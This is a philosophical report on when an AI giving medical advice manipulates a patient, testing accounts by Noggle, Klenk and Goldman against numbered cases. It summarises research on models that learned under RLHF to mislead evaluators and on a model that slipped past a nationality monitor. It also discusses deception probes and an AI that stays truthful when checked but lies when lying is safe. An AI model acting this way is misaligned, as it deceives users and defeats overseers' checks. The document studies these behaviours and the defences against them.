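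If reasons are the person's evidence, the influencer has a lot of control over them. In Case 3, nearly everything Ana knows about the treatments comes from the AI, and what it told her does support X. She responds to that evidence as well as anyone could. A defender of this account could also count evidence that was available but that the person didn't have. This works for the doctor's friend, who could have looked up the other trials, but Ana couldn't have interpreted them even if someone had shown them to her.

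The evidence reading also makes whether the AI manipulated Ana in Case 2 depend on which kind of mistake it used, which is hard to believe. If the flaw is a false premise that Ana believes because the AI has usually been right, then her evidence supports the conclusion and she has reasoned well. If all the premises are true but one step is invalid, then the argument gives the conclusion no support, although nobody she can reach could tell her so.

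If reasons are whatever the person takes to be reasons, Cases 2, 3, 4 and 7 are not manipulative, since in each Ana acts on what looks to her like a good reason. This reading is a little more plausible between equals, because the victim, unlike Ana, can usually come to see that the argument was bad by his own standards.

The most promising version of the view therefore combines the facts with Renzo's requirement that the person act for the right reason. It doesn't count honest mistakes as manipulation, because the interference has to be intentional.

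### Would Ana have resisted a bad argument?

The view also suggests a test that does not require reading the AI's intentions. If someone is responding to the reasons in an argument, she should be less willing to accept it when the reasons are bad. So we can ask whether Ana would have resisted if the argument had been unsound. One answer proves little, since anyone can miss a mistake or reject a good argument by accident, but over many arguments of the same kind we can measure her *discrimination*:

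$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{sound}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{unsound})$$

Discrimination is 1 for someone who accepts all the sound arguments and none of the unsound ones, and 0 for someone who accepts both kinds equally often. The formula is this report's own way of comparing the cases, and Hanna, Gorin and Renzo do not use it.

In a made-up example, a doctor listening to an equally qualified colleague accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments and 40 per cent of the unsound ones, so his discrimination is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Ana, listening to the AI, also accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments, but she accepts 88 per cent of the unsound ones, so her discrimination is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. She rejects some arguments, perhaps because she finds them confusing or is tired, but whether she rejects an argument depends very little on whether it is sound.

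Her score is 0.02 in both Case 1, where the argument is sound, and Case 2. The score measures how well she can sort a whole class of arguments, and she sorts them equally badly whichever one the AI gives her. This is a problem for the test, because any threshold that classifies the AI's conduct in Case 2 as manipulation also classifies its conduct in Case 1 as manipulation.

One reply is that the test rests on a mistaken view of what it is to respond to a reason. On one view in the free will literature, someone responds to a reason if it explains what she does in the right way, whatever she would have done otherwise. A student who follows a valid proof line by line responds to the proof, even if a clever forgery would also have fooled him. This seems right about the student, but it doesn't show that Ana responds to the argument. She can't follow it as the student follows the proof, so she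 accepts it because it looks thorough and comes from the AI, and the same two facts explain her acceptance in Case 2.

The score is more useful for comparing two ways of giving the same advice. Suppose the AI could have presented its analysis so that Ana, or a doctor helping her, would have caught half of the mistakes, but it chose a more obscure presentation because she would then catch almost none. That choice lowers her discrimination, which looks like interference. But in Ana's cases she can't catch the flaw however the AI presents it, so most of the deficit comes from the gap.

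### Training that raises acceptance of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) measured the second half of the formula. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what people approve of. Evaluators checked answers a model gave before and after this training, on questions about long reading passages and on programming problems. They had roughly three to ten minutes per answer, and the researchers knew which answers were correct.

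After the training, evaluators approved more answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

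In 2025, other researchers reviewed the code and reported serious bugs in the training setup, which they thought could account for much of the effect. They didn't find the effect when they corrected one of the experiments. They did not dispute that training on human approval rewards a model for misleading people. The 2024 figures are therefore more useful for illustrating how discrimination could fall than for estimating how far it does fall. The models involved are also long out of date.

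More recent evidence also suggests that people are poor at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which is roughly what we would expect if that were true. The study didn't measure this ability, because participants judged whole conversations rather than matched sound and unsound arguments.

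### Reasons for trusting the source

Defenders of the view can give a better reply to the problem with Cases 1 and 2 by arguing that the test looked for Ana's response to the wrong reasons. She can't respond to the reasons in the argument, but she can respond to reasons for trusting whoever gave it to her. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that no individual has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on experts for much of what they know. They also mention the reliabilist view that a system can give justified answers without understanding the truth, provided it tracks the truth reliably.

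The example shows how much the source matters. If a share *p* of the AI's arguments are sound, then the share of the arguments Ana accepts that are sound is

$$\frac{0.90\,p}{0.90\,p + 0.88\,(1-p)}$$

For the doctor and his colleague, 0.40 replaces 0.88.

| | Accepted arguments that are sound, if 95% of all the arguments are | Accepted arguments that are sound, if half are |
|---|---|---|
| Equals (0.90 and 0.40) | 98% | 69% |
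| Wide gap (0.90 and 0.88) | 95% | 51% |

Ana's judgment adds almost nothing in either column. If 95 per cent of the AI's arguments are sound, so are about 95 per cent of the ones she accepts, and if half are sound, so are barely more than half of the ones she accepts. The doctor's judgment helps when his colleague is unreliable, since 69 per cent of the arguments he accepts are sound when only 50 per cent of those he hears are. Ana has to protect herself by choosing a reliable source.

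We should ask whether she would have refused to rely on the AI if it had been unreliable. Suppose independent tests of the AI exist, she knows the results, and she would have looked elsewhere if they had been poor. Then in Case 1 she responds well to the reasons she can assess. The AI's warning helps, because she learns from it that whether to trust the AI matters more than whether the argument sounds convincing. On this reply, Case 1 is not manipulation, and neither is most honest medical advice.

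But her reasons for trusting the AI can be just as good in Case 2. An AI whose arguments are sound 95 per cent of the time still gives some unsound ones, and Ana can't tell that this is one of them. The two cases differ because in Case 2 the AI gave her the argument despite registering it as unsound. Gorin's definition applies to this directly, because it concerns whether the influence tracks reasons. Renzo's applies if we can say that the AI intended her to fall short. Ana's response doesn't reveal whether the influence tracked reasons or what the AI intended.

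### Goldman's novice and two experts

How a person could have good reasons for trusting someone she can't evaluate is an old problem. Alvin Goldman gave the standard treatment in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which a novice has to decide between two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that she could use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's,
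- whether other experts agree with one of them,
- what people who assess experts think of them, including through qualifications,
- the experts' interests and biases, and
- their track records.

Goldman suggests that a novice can sometimes judge experts indirectly even if she can't follow their arguments, for example by noticing that one expert answers every objection smoothly while the other keeps failing to respond. This is a reasonable clue when two people of similar ability are debating, but a poor one for an AI that can answer any objection fluently whichever side it is on. If two AI systems of unequal ability disagree, the smoother one may just be the more capable debater.

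Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they didn't reach their views independently. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his own testimony. If five AI systems recommended X to Ana, their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached that view independently. But they may make the same mistake if they learned from much of the same text or are copies of the same model.

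This leaves interests, assessments by others and track records. Ana can ask who built the AI and whether they earn more from treatment X. She can also ask whether a hospital or regulator has tested the AI. Goldman explains that a novice can check an expert's track record because some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. For example, a layperson can't evaluate an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse on a certain date years from now, but she can look up on that day and see whether it happens.

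Some medical claims work like this, such as a prediction about how a scan will look next month, but Ana's main question doesn't. She will see only one outcome, and the better treatment can still fail, so she will learn little from it about whether the AI advised her well. Somebody else has to collect the relevant record from many patients. Marchal and colleagues want the trustworthiness of AI systems to rest on demonstrable competence, robust falsifiability and good epistemic conduct, and they also want technical systems for tracing where information came from. These proposals would give someone like Ana better reasons for trust without requiring her to follow any of the AI's arguments.

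### When the track record is the trick

Case 7 (misused trust) directly challenges the deference reply. Ana has done what Goldman recommends, since she relied on the AI only after checking its record for months. Her trust responds to evidence, and she would have withdrawn it if the AI had been caught in a mistake. But an AI could have built up this record to gain her trust and then misuse it.

Suppose Ana checked 50 claims and all were correct. An AI that gets each claim right 90 per cent of the time, independently, would produce this record only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.90 to the power of 50), so the record is strong evidence against that kind of unreliability. But it can't distinguish a perfectly honest AI from one that tells the truth whenever Ana can check and lies when lying is useful and safe, because both would produce a perfect record every time. Checking another 500 claims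 of the same kind would not help.

The verdict now depends on what counts as a reason. If Ana's reasons are her evidence, she has responded to them properly, so nothing has interfered with her and the AI has not manipulated her. If her reasons are the facts, she has not responded to them properly, because the claim she relied on was false, and on Renzo's definition the AI manipulated her if it intended this. Case 1 is not manipulation on either reading, since the AI was reliable and X was better. The facts reading is therefore the better one, because it gives the right verdict in both cases. But to reach that verdict in the second case, a person has to know that the claim was false and what the AI was doing when it made the claim.

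Experts could provide better evidence by checking a random sample of the claims that patients cannot check, without the AI knowing in advance which ones. An AI that lied only when it seemed safe would then sometimes get caught. Later patients would have a reason for trust that helps distinguish an honest AI from a strategic one. These checks wouldn't change the verdict on what happened to Ana.

### Persuasive AI and beliefs formed through argument

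So far Ana has dealt with one source whose reliability she can ask about. People also pick up arguments from articles, conversations and posts without knowing who or what produced them. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, argues that AI could damage this way of forming beliefs. It claims that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that technical problems in training make it plausible that such AI will not be reliably truthful. If persuasive AI arguments become widespread, being convinced by an argument will no longer give us much reason to believe its conclusion.

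The paper describes the damage as "undercutting defeat", a term from the theory of knowledge. Suppose a wall looks red to you, and then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Its looking red no longer supports the belief that it is red, though it may still be red. Similarly, suppose you learn that persuasive AI produces many of the arguments you meet, and that it argues equally well for false conclusions. This takes away the support you thought an argument gave its conclusion, but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

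The other main concern raised in the paper is that such systems will intensify bad habits like motivated reasoning. Someone who already wants to believe a conclusion could ask for an excellent argument for it and get one in seconds.

McKenna disputes the first premise. *Sophistry on steroids?* interprets the research as suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and argues that the main danger is a few powerful actors dominating the supply of arguments on important issues. That estimate of AI's persuasiveness now seems out of date for text conversations, because AI was more persuasive than people in the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers. But its lead was far smaller than the overwhelming persuasive power that the first premise predicts.

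Ana's beliefs may lose their warrant even if the AI is not overwhelmingly persuasive, though. In the example, the loss depends on the ratio between how often she accepts sound arguments and how often she accepts unsound ones. An AI that persuaded her only 30 per cent of the time would undercut her beliefs just as much if it succeeded equally often with sound and unsound arguments. Greater persuasiveness makes the problem more common, but being convinced is such poor evidence because Ana is bad at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

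The argument therefore applies only when a person cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones, a substantial share of those she meets are unsound, and she has no good way of picking out reliable sources. In the example, her position is bad when half the arguments are sound and quite good when 95 per cent are, although her discrimination is 0.02 in both cases. Her position is also bad if she does not know which case she is in, as is probably normal for someone reading anonymous arguments online. A mathematician who has a Lean proof and a clear check that the formal statement is the right one has little to worry about.

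Where the conditions do hold, people can be right to ignore honest sources too. If the AI in Case 1 had sent Ana its sound argument anonymously, she would have had no better reason to accept it than to accept the flawed one in Case 2. The AI would not have manipulated her, but she would have been right to ignore the argument.

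## Manipulation as steering someone below standards for belief

Case 1 (sound argument) and Case 2 (hidden flaw) look the same to Ana, but the AI registers its argument as unsound only in Case 2. On the trickery account, this difference determines whether the AI manipulates Ana, because manipulation depends on what the influencer attempts, whether or not the other person could have noticed it.

### Noggle's definition

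Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, set out to find what eight very different tactics have in common. They include a swindler posing as a police officer, a charity that doesn't mention how much of its money goes on salaries, and a man who sulks until his friend gives in. In another, students supposedly train the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he steps towards the door. Some of these tactics involve lies and others don't. Noggle's answer is that each is an attempt to lead someone astray. There are standards that our beliefs, desires and emotions should meet, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short, or further short than they already do:

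- A belief should be true.
- When someone is deciding what to do, she should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the decision.
- Her desires should match her own view of what she has most reason to do. Temptation makes her want something else more.
- An emotion should suit the situation. It should rest on true beliefs, and it should make things stand out only as much as they matter.

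Shakespeare's Iago violates most of these standards. He hints that Othello's wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful with Cassio, until Othello treats as evidence a misplaced handkerchief that he would normally have thought unimportant. Iago also draws Othello's attention to things Othello believes but Iago knows are false. Othello comes to believe falsely that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and then feels a jealousy that would be appropriate only if she had been. Iago plays on this jealousy until Othello kills her.

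Noggle defines manipulation by the direction of an influence rather than its method, which avoids the main problem with the loose form of the bypassing account. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, doesn't manipulate him. Nor does a therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient thinks best. The same methods become manipulative when the aim is to produce too much pity or a desire that the patient has reason to reject.

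### Bad reasons and self-interest

Claudia Mills gave a narrower definition in 1995. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows they are bad. This describes Case 2 almost exactly. But Noggle points out that people who work on someone's emotions often give no reasons. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a seller who bakes cookies before showing a house so that the smell will make buyers more inclined to bid.

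Barnhill thinks Noggle is nearly right but counts too much as manipulation. She requires the attempt to succeed, and she excludes lying, intimidation and secretly drugging someone. She also adds a condition about self-interest, which she illustrates with two cases. In one, a father thinks his daughter's holiday is too expensive, so he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels far guiltier than he thinks she should, and cancels. In the other, an adviser tells a president that tough-looking decisions, such as invading a country, will get him re-elected. The president's self-interest is excessive and the adviser has encouraged it, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given advice.

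She therefore adds that the person must fall short in a way that is typically against their own interests, or is likely to be in the circumstances. The word "typically" allows the definition to cover manipulation that benefits the person. For example, Barnhill thinks that a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine manipulates him, even though she does him good.

These changes affect two of Ana's cases. Case 7 (misused trust) becomes deception but not manipulation, because the AI lies. Case 4 (substitute argument) could still be manipulation even though X is the better treatment, because being convinced by invalid arguments is typically bad for people.

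### Charm, nagging and weakness of will

Some tactics that people call manipulative don't seem to produce a faulty mental state. A parent whose teenager has nagged her for weeks to buy a phone may buy it while correctly believing that it is a waste of money. Someone who does a favour for a charming colleague may know that the charm is deliberate and enjoy it anyway.

Noggle already replied to the sulking case in his 1996 paper. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing the restaurant, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than he knows it deserves. She has no false belief about what he wants, but his wishes take up too much of her attention.

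Noggle has since given a more general reply with his Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In the 2025 version, mistakes can include faulty mental states and acting against one's own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. The nagged parent makes the second kind of mistake if she thinks she should refuse but buys the phone anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia says this explanation of pressure probably won't convince everyone, and cites Shlomo Cohen's criticism of it. An obvious difficulty is that the parent may decide that peace and quiet is worth the price of a phone. She then acts on her best judgment, yet the nagging still looks manipulative. This is a serious problem for a general definition of manipulation, but it doesn't affect Ana's cases much, because the AI never wears her down.

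### Whose standards count

Reasonable people disagree about how much fear or anger a situation calls for, and about which facts are relevant. A definition based on standards therefore needs to specify whether it uses the influencer's view of those standards, the target's view or the correct view, if there is one.

Noggle chooses the influencer's standards, partly because of a parallel with lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, while someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. Noggle also thinks that people should be able to tell whether they are manipulating someone, because forbidding manipulation makes little sense if they can't.

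The choice matters when the AI is wrong about its own argument. In the table, Ana finds the argument convincing in every case. "Correct standard" means that the AI manipulates her if it deliberately gets her to accept an argument that is in fact unsound.

| | AI's standard | Ana's standard | Correct standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument is unsound and the AI registers this (Case 2) | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
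| Argument is unsound but the AI registers it as sound | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Argument is sound but the AI registers it as unsound | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

Ana's own standard is the least useful, because a successful trick always looks fine to its victim. One could apply only her general standards, such as that arguments should be sound, but someone would still have to decide whether this argument meets them. Using a person's own standards also fails when she already expects too much of herself. If she thinks she ought to feel guilty about everything, a guilt trip doesn't make her fall short of her ideals.

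In the middle row, the AI is sincere but mistaken. By the correct standard, it manipulates Ana, and every honest doctor who relies on a trial that later turns out to be fraudulent manipulates his patients. That seems wrong, since the doctor made a mistake and did not trick anyone. The influencer's standard classifies this case better, although Ana gets the worse treatment either way.

Noggle objects that there may be no correct standard for relevance or for emotions. This is less of a problem for Ana's arguments, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. It is more of a problem for Case 6 (heightened fear), because experts who agree about the risk of an anaesthetic could still disagree about how frightened someone should be.

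In later work, Noggle suggested using the influencer's standard to decide whether someone is guilty of manipulation and an objective standard for public policy. This division makes sense for AI. A hospital choosing a system needs to know whether it leads patients to unsound conclusions, regardless of what the system registers about those conclusions. But the word "manipulation" would then have two meanings, and the proposal does not explain how they are related.

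### Werner's criticism of the influencer's standard

Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that people with terrible views about what is good for others escape the charge of manipulation too easily. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel afraid and inferior. Judged by his own standard, the principal doesn't manipulate her, because he is moving her towards what he considers her ideal state.

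Werner's more extreme character, Egon, thinks that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve Egon. By that standard, he can lie and play on people's emotions without manipulating anyone. When he occasionally tells someone a useful truth out of kindness, he is leading that person astray by his own standards, so his kindness counts as manipulation.

An AI could be like Egon. Suppose a system registers an argument for X as unsound but treats believing in X as ideal for Ana, because its developers rewarded it when patients chose X. On the influencer's standard, Case 2 would then no longer be manipulation.

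We can partly solve this problem by using Werner's distinction between general standards and whether a particular belief or argument meets them. We hold the general standards fixed for everyone, for instance that beliefs should be true and arguments sound, and use the influencer's view only to decide whether a particular belief or argument meets them. Egon then manipulates people whenever he convinces them of things he thinks are false, and so does the AI that resembles him. The principal still doesn't count as a manipulator, because he accepts that fear should fit the situation but has racist views about which situations call for it. We use this version of the influencer's standard in the verdicts below.

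Werner also thinks the standard gives too little guidance to people who want to avoid manipulating anyone. They have to use their own ideals, but also judge what is ideal for the other person, who may have different values and needs. It is unclear how far they should put themselves in that person's position. This is a particular problem for an adviser whose abilities are very different from Ana's, because the adviser's best reason for believing something may be one she could never use.

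### Verdicts on the simpler cases

Case 1 is not manipulation, because the AI offers an argument it registers as sound and tells Ana what she would be relying on. Case 2 is manipulation, because the AI tries to get her to accept a conclusion the argument doesn't support. Noggle counts Case 7 as manipulation because he treats lying as a form of it.

These verdicts don't depend on the size of the gap. Suppose a doctor knowingly gives an equally qualified colleague an invalid argument. The trick will succeed less often with the colleague than with Ana, but the verdict is the same because the attempt is the same. On Barnhill's version, which requires success, a wider gap means that more attempts count as manipulation because more of them succeed, but a successful attempt is manipulation whatever the size of the gap.

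The description of case 6 doesn't give enough information to decide whether the AI manipulates Ana. Noggle says that to decide whether one person manipulates another into anger, we have to know how angry the influencer thinks the other person should be, how angry he thinks that person already is, and how he expects his behaviour to change this. The same applies to Ana's fear. The AI manipulates her if it judges the danger of the anaesthetic to be small and expects its remarks to terrify her, but if it greatly overestimates the danger, its warning is sincere, though mistaken.

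Case 5 (trained for agreement) does not count as manipulation by the influencer's standard, because nothing in the system registers the argument as good or bad. Michael Klenk's carelessness account may suit this case better. Whether an AI can have intentions also matters, since Noggle's definition requires an attempt.

### When every statement is true

In Case 3 (selected truths), everything the AI tells Ana is true, so it may not be obvious which of her beliefs is faulty. One answer, based on Noggle's standard for attention, is that she should be attending to all the relevant truths, but the AI has kept some from her. Noggle confirms in a footnote that deliberately omitting relevant information counts as manipulation, as it does for the charity that hides its overheads.

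This works if the AI judges the missing trials to be good evidence against X. But it might judge that they were badly run, and leave them out because it expects Ana to take them too seriously. From the AI's point of view, it is then helping her focus on what is relevant.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses this kind of omission. His example is a woman who defends a strongly pro-choice position to a friend. She doesn't mention certain true facts about fetal development, because she thinks that he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

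- the persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim,
- she believes that the claim is true and justified,
- she knows of accurate information that he might treat as important evidence against it,
- she deliberately leaves it out because it might mislead him, and
- he has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

Breakey says that even if the friend's belief is true, it is not "resiliently well-supported". The friend doesn't know the case against it and may abandon it as soon as someone tells him the missing facts. Similarly, Ana might lose confidence in X if her brother found one of the missing trials online, and she wouldn't know how to answer him.

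But this makes resilience a further standard for beliefs, and an AI might not treat it as one. Another of Breakey's observations explains the fault more simply. People who try to persuade others usually present themselves as frank and fully informed, because this makes them more convincing. If Ana asked for advice and got a confident summary, she probably thinks she has heard the important evidence on both sides. That belief is false, and the AI can tell that it is false. Case 3 can therefore count as manipulation by the influencer's standard even when the AI sincerely thinks the missing trials are worthless.

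This explanation depends on what Ana expects. People know that a salesman won't list his product's drawbacks, and judges tell jurors that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence. Breakey thinks doctors are in a more ambiguous position. Patients expect them to focus on the science, but doctors also need informed consent, so a patient may expect to hear anything the doctor thinks she would find relevant.

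An AI that has read every published trial has to leave out nearly all of what it knows. Breakey doesn't object to persuaders who concentrate on their best points when time is short, though he thinks this excuse is weaker in a long conversation. The deciding factor is whether the AI left out the contrary trials to save space or to keep Ana's agreement. It could also tell her that some trials favour Y and that it gives them little weight for reasons she can't check. She can benefit from knowing that those trials exist even if she can't interpret them.

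### A true belief with a bad basis

In Case 4, Ana correctly believes that X is better, but she believes it because of an argument the AI registers as invalid. Whether this is manipulation depends on which epistemic ideal we use.

If the ideal is truth, her belief about X meets it. The AI may have moved her closer to the truth, since without the argument she might have chosen Y. But she has probably also come to believe that the simple argument shows X to be better. This second belief is false and the AI registers it as false, so the AI can be cleared of manipulation only if the second belief doesn't matter.

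If the ideal is that the evidence should support a belief, the answer depends on how reliable the AI is. When the AI has a good record, its recommendation is itself evidence for X, so Ana could have plenty of evidence for her belief even though the argument adds none.

If the ideal is for a belief to have a good basis, Ana's belief falls short. She may have a good reason to believe that X is better, namely that a reliable AI recommends it, but she doesn't believe it for that reason. Noggle's 1996 standards for belief mention only truth and relevance. He has since discussed which mental processes are appropriate for producing an emotion, so a similar standard for beliefs would be a natural addition. Mills's definition doesn't need this addition, because the AI has given Ana a faulty argument disguised as a sound one. Renzo's clause about wrong reasons leads to the same verdict.

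Noggle's definition gives no way to weigh a gain in truth against a loss in basis. Whether Case 4 is manipulation also depends on the best basis for belief available to Ana. If the ideal is to understand the real argument, she could never have reached it, so the AI took nothing away from her. But she could have knowingly taken the AI's word, as in Case 1, and it gave her a fake argument instead. This seems the best reason to call Case 4 manipulation, although someone who cares mainly about whether patients choose the right treatment could reasonably disagree.

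### Finding out what an AI takes to be true

Noggle admits that his definition makes it hard to tell whether anyone else is acting manipulatively. He advises encouraging people to examine their own intentions rather than setting up a system of blame. This is little help to Ana, because to apply the influencer's standard in Case 2, somebody has to find out that the AI registers the argument as unsound. Asking the AI would work only if it were honest about this.

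Researchers have tried to read such facts from inside the model using probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and estimates whether the model is being deceptive. To train and test a probe, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we don't have enough good examples. A false answer may be an honest mistake, and a model told to play a liar may just be acting. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what it believes.

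Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been planning to hide something, or only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. The difference matters on Noggle's definition, because only the plan would be an attempt to lead someone astray.

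Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that simple probes can perform unevenly. They tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, mainly from a small model, Gemma 2 9B. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random deceptive answer than to a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

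| Probe | Mean AUC over the ten sets |
|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each set, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The standard probe scored between 0.984, on a set where the model was explicitly told to lie, and 0.374, which is worse than guessing. It also wrongly flagged fiction as deceptive, along with a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues built probes for 16 types of deception, including partial truths and concealment, and tested them on artificial examples of each type. Only half of the probes ranked among the top three for the type they were built to detect.

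Larger probes with far more training data have done much better on a narrower task. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. As in Noggle's parallel with lying, such a statement can happen to be true. In one experiment, two models denied having a certain hidden goal. Researchers had given the goal to only one of them, so only that model's denial was a lie. The best probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUC of 0.995. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

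A hospital could still misread those low error rates. If 1 denial in 100 were a lie, the probe would flag about 94 lies and 297 honest denials in every 10,000, so only about 24 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The experiment also depended on knowing which model had the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes. The conversation may contain clear evidence for a fact, the model may state the fact once they remove an incentive to deny it, or its training may have required it to learn the fact. The second kind could be gathered even where no expert can assess the answer. Someone could give Ana's argument back to the AI, without her records or any reason to favour X, and ask it to grade the reasoning. If it graded the argument as unsound, that would be evidence that it registered the flaw when it advised her, unless the new prompt had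 changed what it believed.

Case 7 is the closest match for these probes, because the AI asserts something that it registers as false. In Case 2 every premise may be true, so a probe may have nothing to detect until someone asks the AI whether its argument is sound. Hollinsworth and colleagues already use such follow-up questions to catch sabotage, for example by asking whether the model did anything the user hadn't asked for. A similar question about omitted evidence might help with Case 3, but that would extend their method, which isn't meant to detect true but misleading statements. In Case 6 the AI could describe the anaesthetic accurately, so the investigators would have to find out how much fear the AI considered appropriate.

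## Definitions that do not depend on the AI's intentions

Case 5 (trained for agreement) is a problem for the trickery account because there may be nobody trying to mislead Ana. Noggle's definition requires an attempt to make someone fall short of the manipulator's own standards. The system makes no such attempt, and the developers may have assumed that good arguments would win the most agreement. If manipulation requires an intention, nobody has manipulated Ana, which is awkward for anyone who would call the careless salesman manipulative.

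Even if an AI has intentions, they are hard to identify. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) points out that we understand other people through introspection, inborn social abilities and a long shared culture, and have nothing comparable for AI. Tarsney thinks researchers may soon agree on how to find out what a language model believes, but he expects desires and intentions to be much harder. Sometimes we can look at the user's intentions instead, as when a scammer gets a model to write phishing emails. But if a political campaign uses a model to write individual messages to voters, some may be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

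### Calling a machine a manipulator

Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulative Machines*, ask what it could mean to say that a machine manipulates people. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short presentation of their view, gives an invented example. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows American users far-right videos urging insurrection, along with gun advertisements. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others are repelled but keep watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

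One option is to treat "the algorithm manipulates people" as a loose way of talking about whoever built it. This doesn't fit the example, because the engineer wasn't trying to manipulate anyone. Another is to define manipulation without intentions, as any influence that makes people's beliefs, emotions or desires fall short of some ideal, for instance by bypassing their reasoning. This definition is too broad. Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without engaging his reasoning, but has not manipulated him. We could also admit that we don't really know what we mean when we call machines manipulative.

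Pepp and colleagues tentatively prefer to change the concept of manipulation so that it fits machines better. On their proposal, a machine's behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour exists. The algorithm shows those videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. But the stranger's effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way.

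The part about explanation fits Case 5 well, since the system argues as it does because such arguments won agreement during training. The part about bypassing doesn't fit, at least in the strict sense, because Ana reads the argument and thinks about it. To count Case 5 as manipulation, we need a different description of what is wrong with the influence.

### Klenk's carelessness account

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk begins by comparing what different influencers care about. A persuader wants the other person to change their mind because they see the reasons to. Someone who coerces also needs reasons, since a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. A manipulator uses whatever method will produce the result he wants. He may give excellent reasons, but only because they work.

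Klenk defines manipulation as influence by a method chosen without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the person. A method reveals reasons if it makes her more likely to do what the reasons support, and to do it because she recognises them. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, as arguments can. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness" but now calls it "indifference", because many manipulators plan carefully.

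He states the account as two conditions, and an influencer who violates either one is manipulating:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer chose a method, it would reveal reasons to the person.

Klenk adds the second condition because of an example in which someone can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so nobody could violate the first condition with him, however bad their motives. But a proof also satisfies the second condition, so it is hard to see how adding it helps. The second condition also implies that a teacher who tries hard to explain something and fails is a manipulator. That seems too harsh, and it conflicts with Klenk's own remark that what matters is the attempt to pick a method that reveals reasons, an idea the first condition expresses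 better.

Under the first condition, the system in Case 5 also clearly manipulates Ana, even if its argument is good. The system would still have produced the argument if it had revealed no reason to her, as long as it would have won her agreement.

Klenk argues that the trickery account is wrong to look for a faulty state that the manipulator wants to produce. Besides cases of pressure, he describes a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to pick it. The manager wants them to eat salad and doesn't care whether they choose it for a bad reason, so if they do, that is a side effect. Klenk also describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. He thinks she manipulates her voters even though they respond reasonably.

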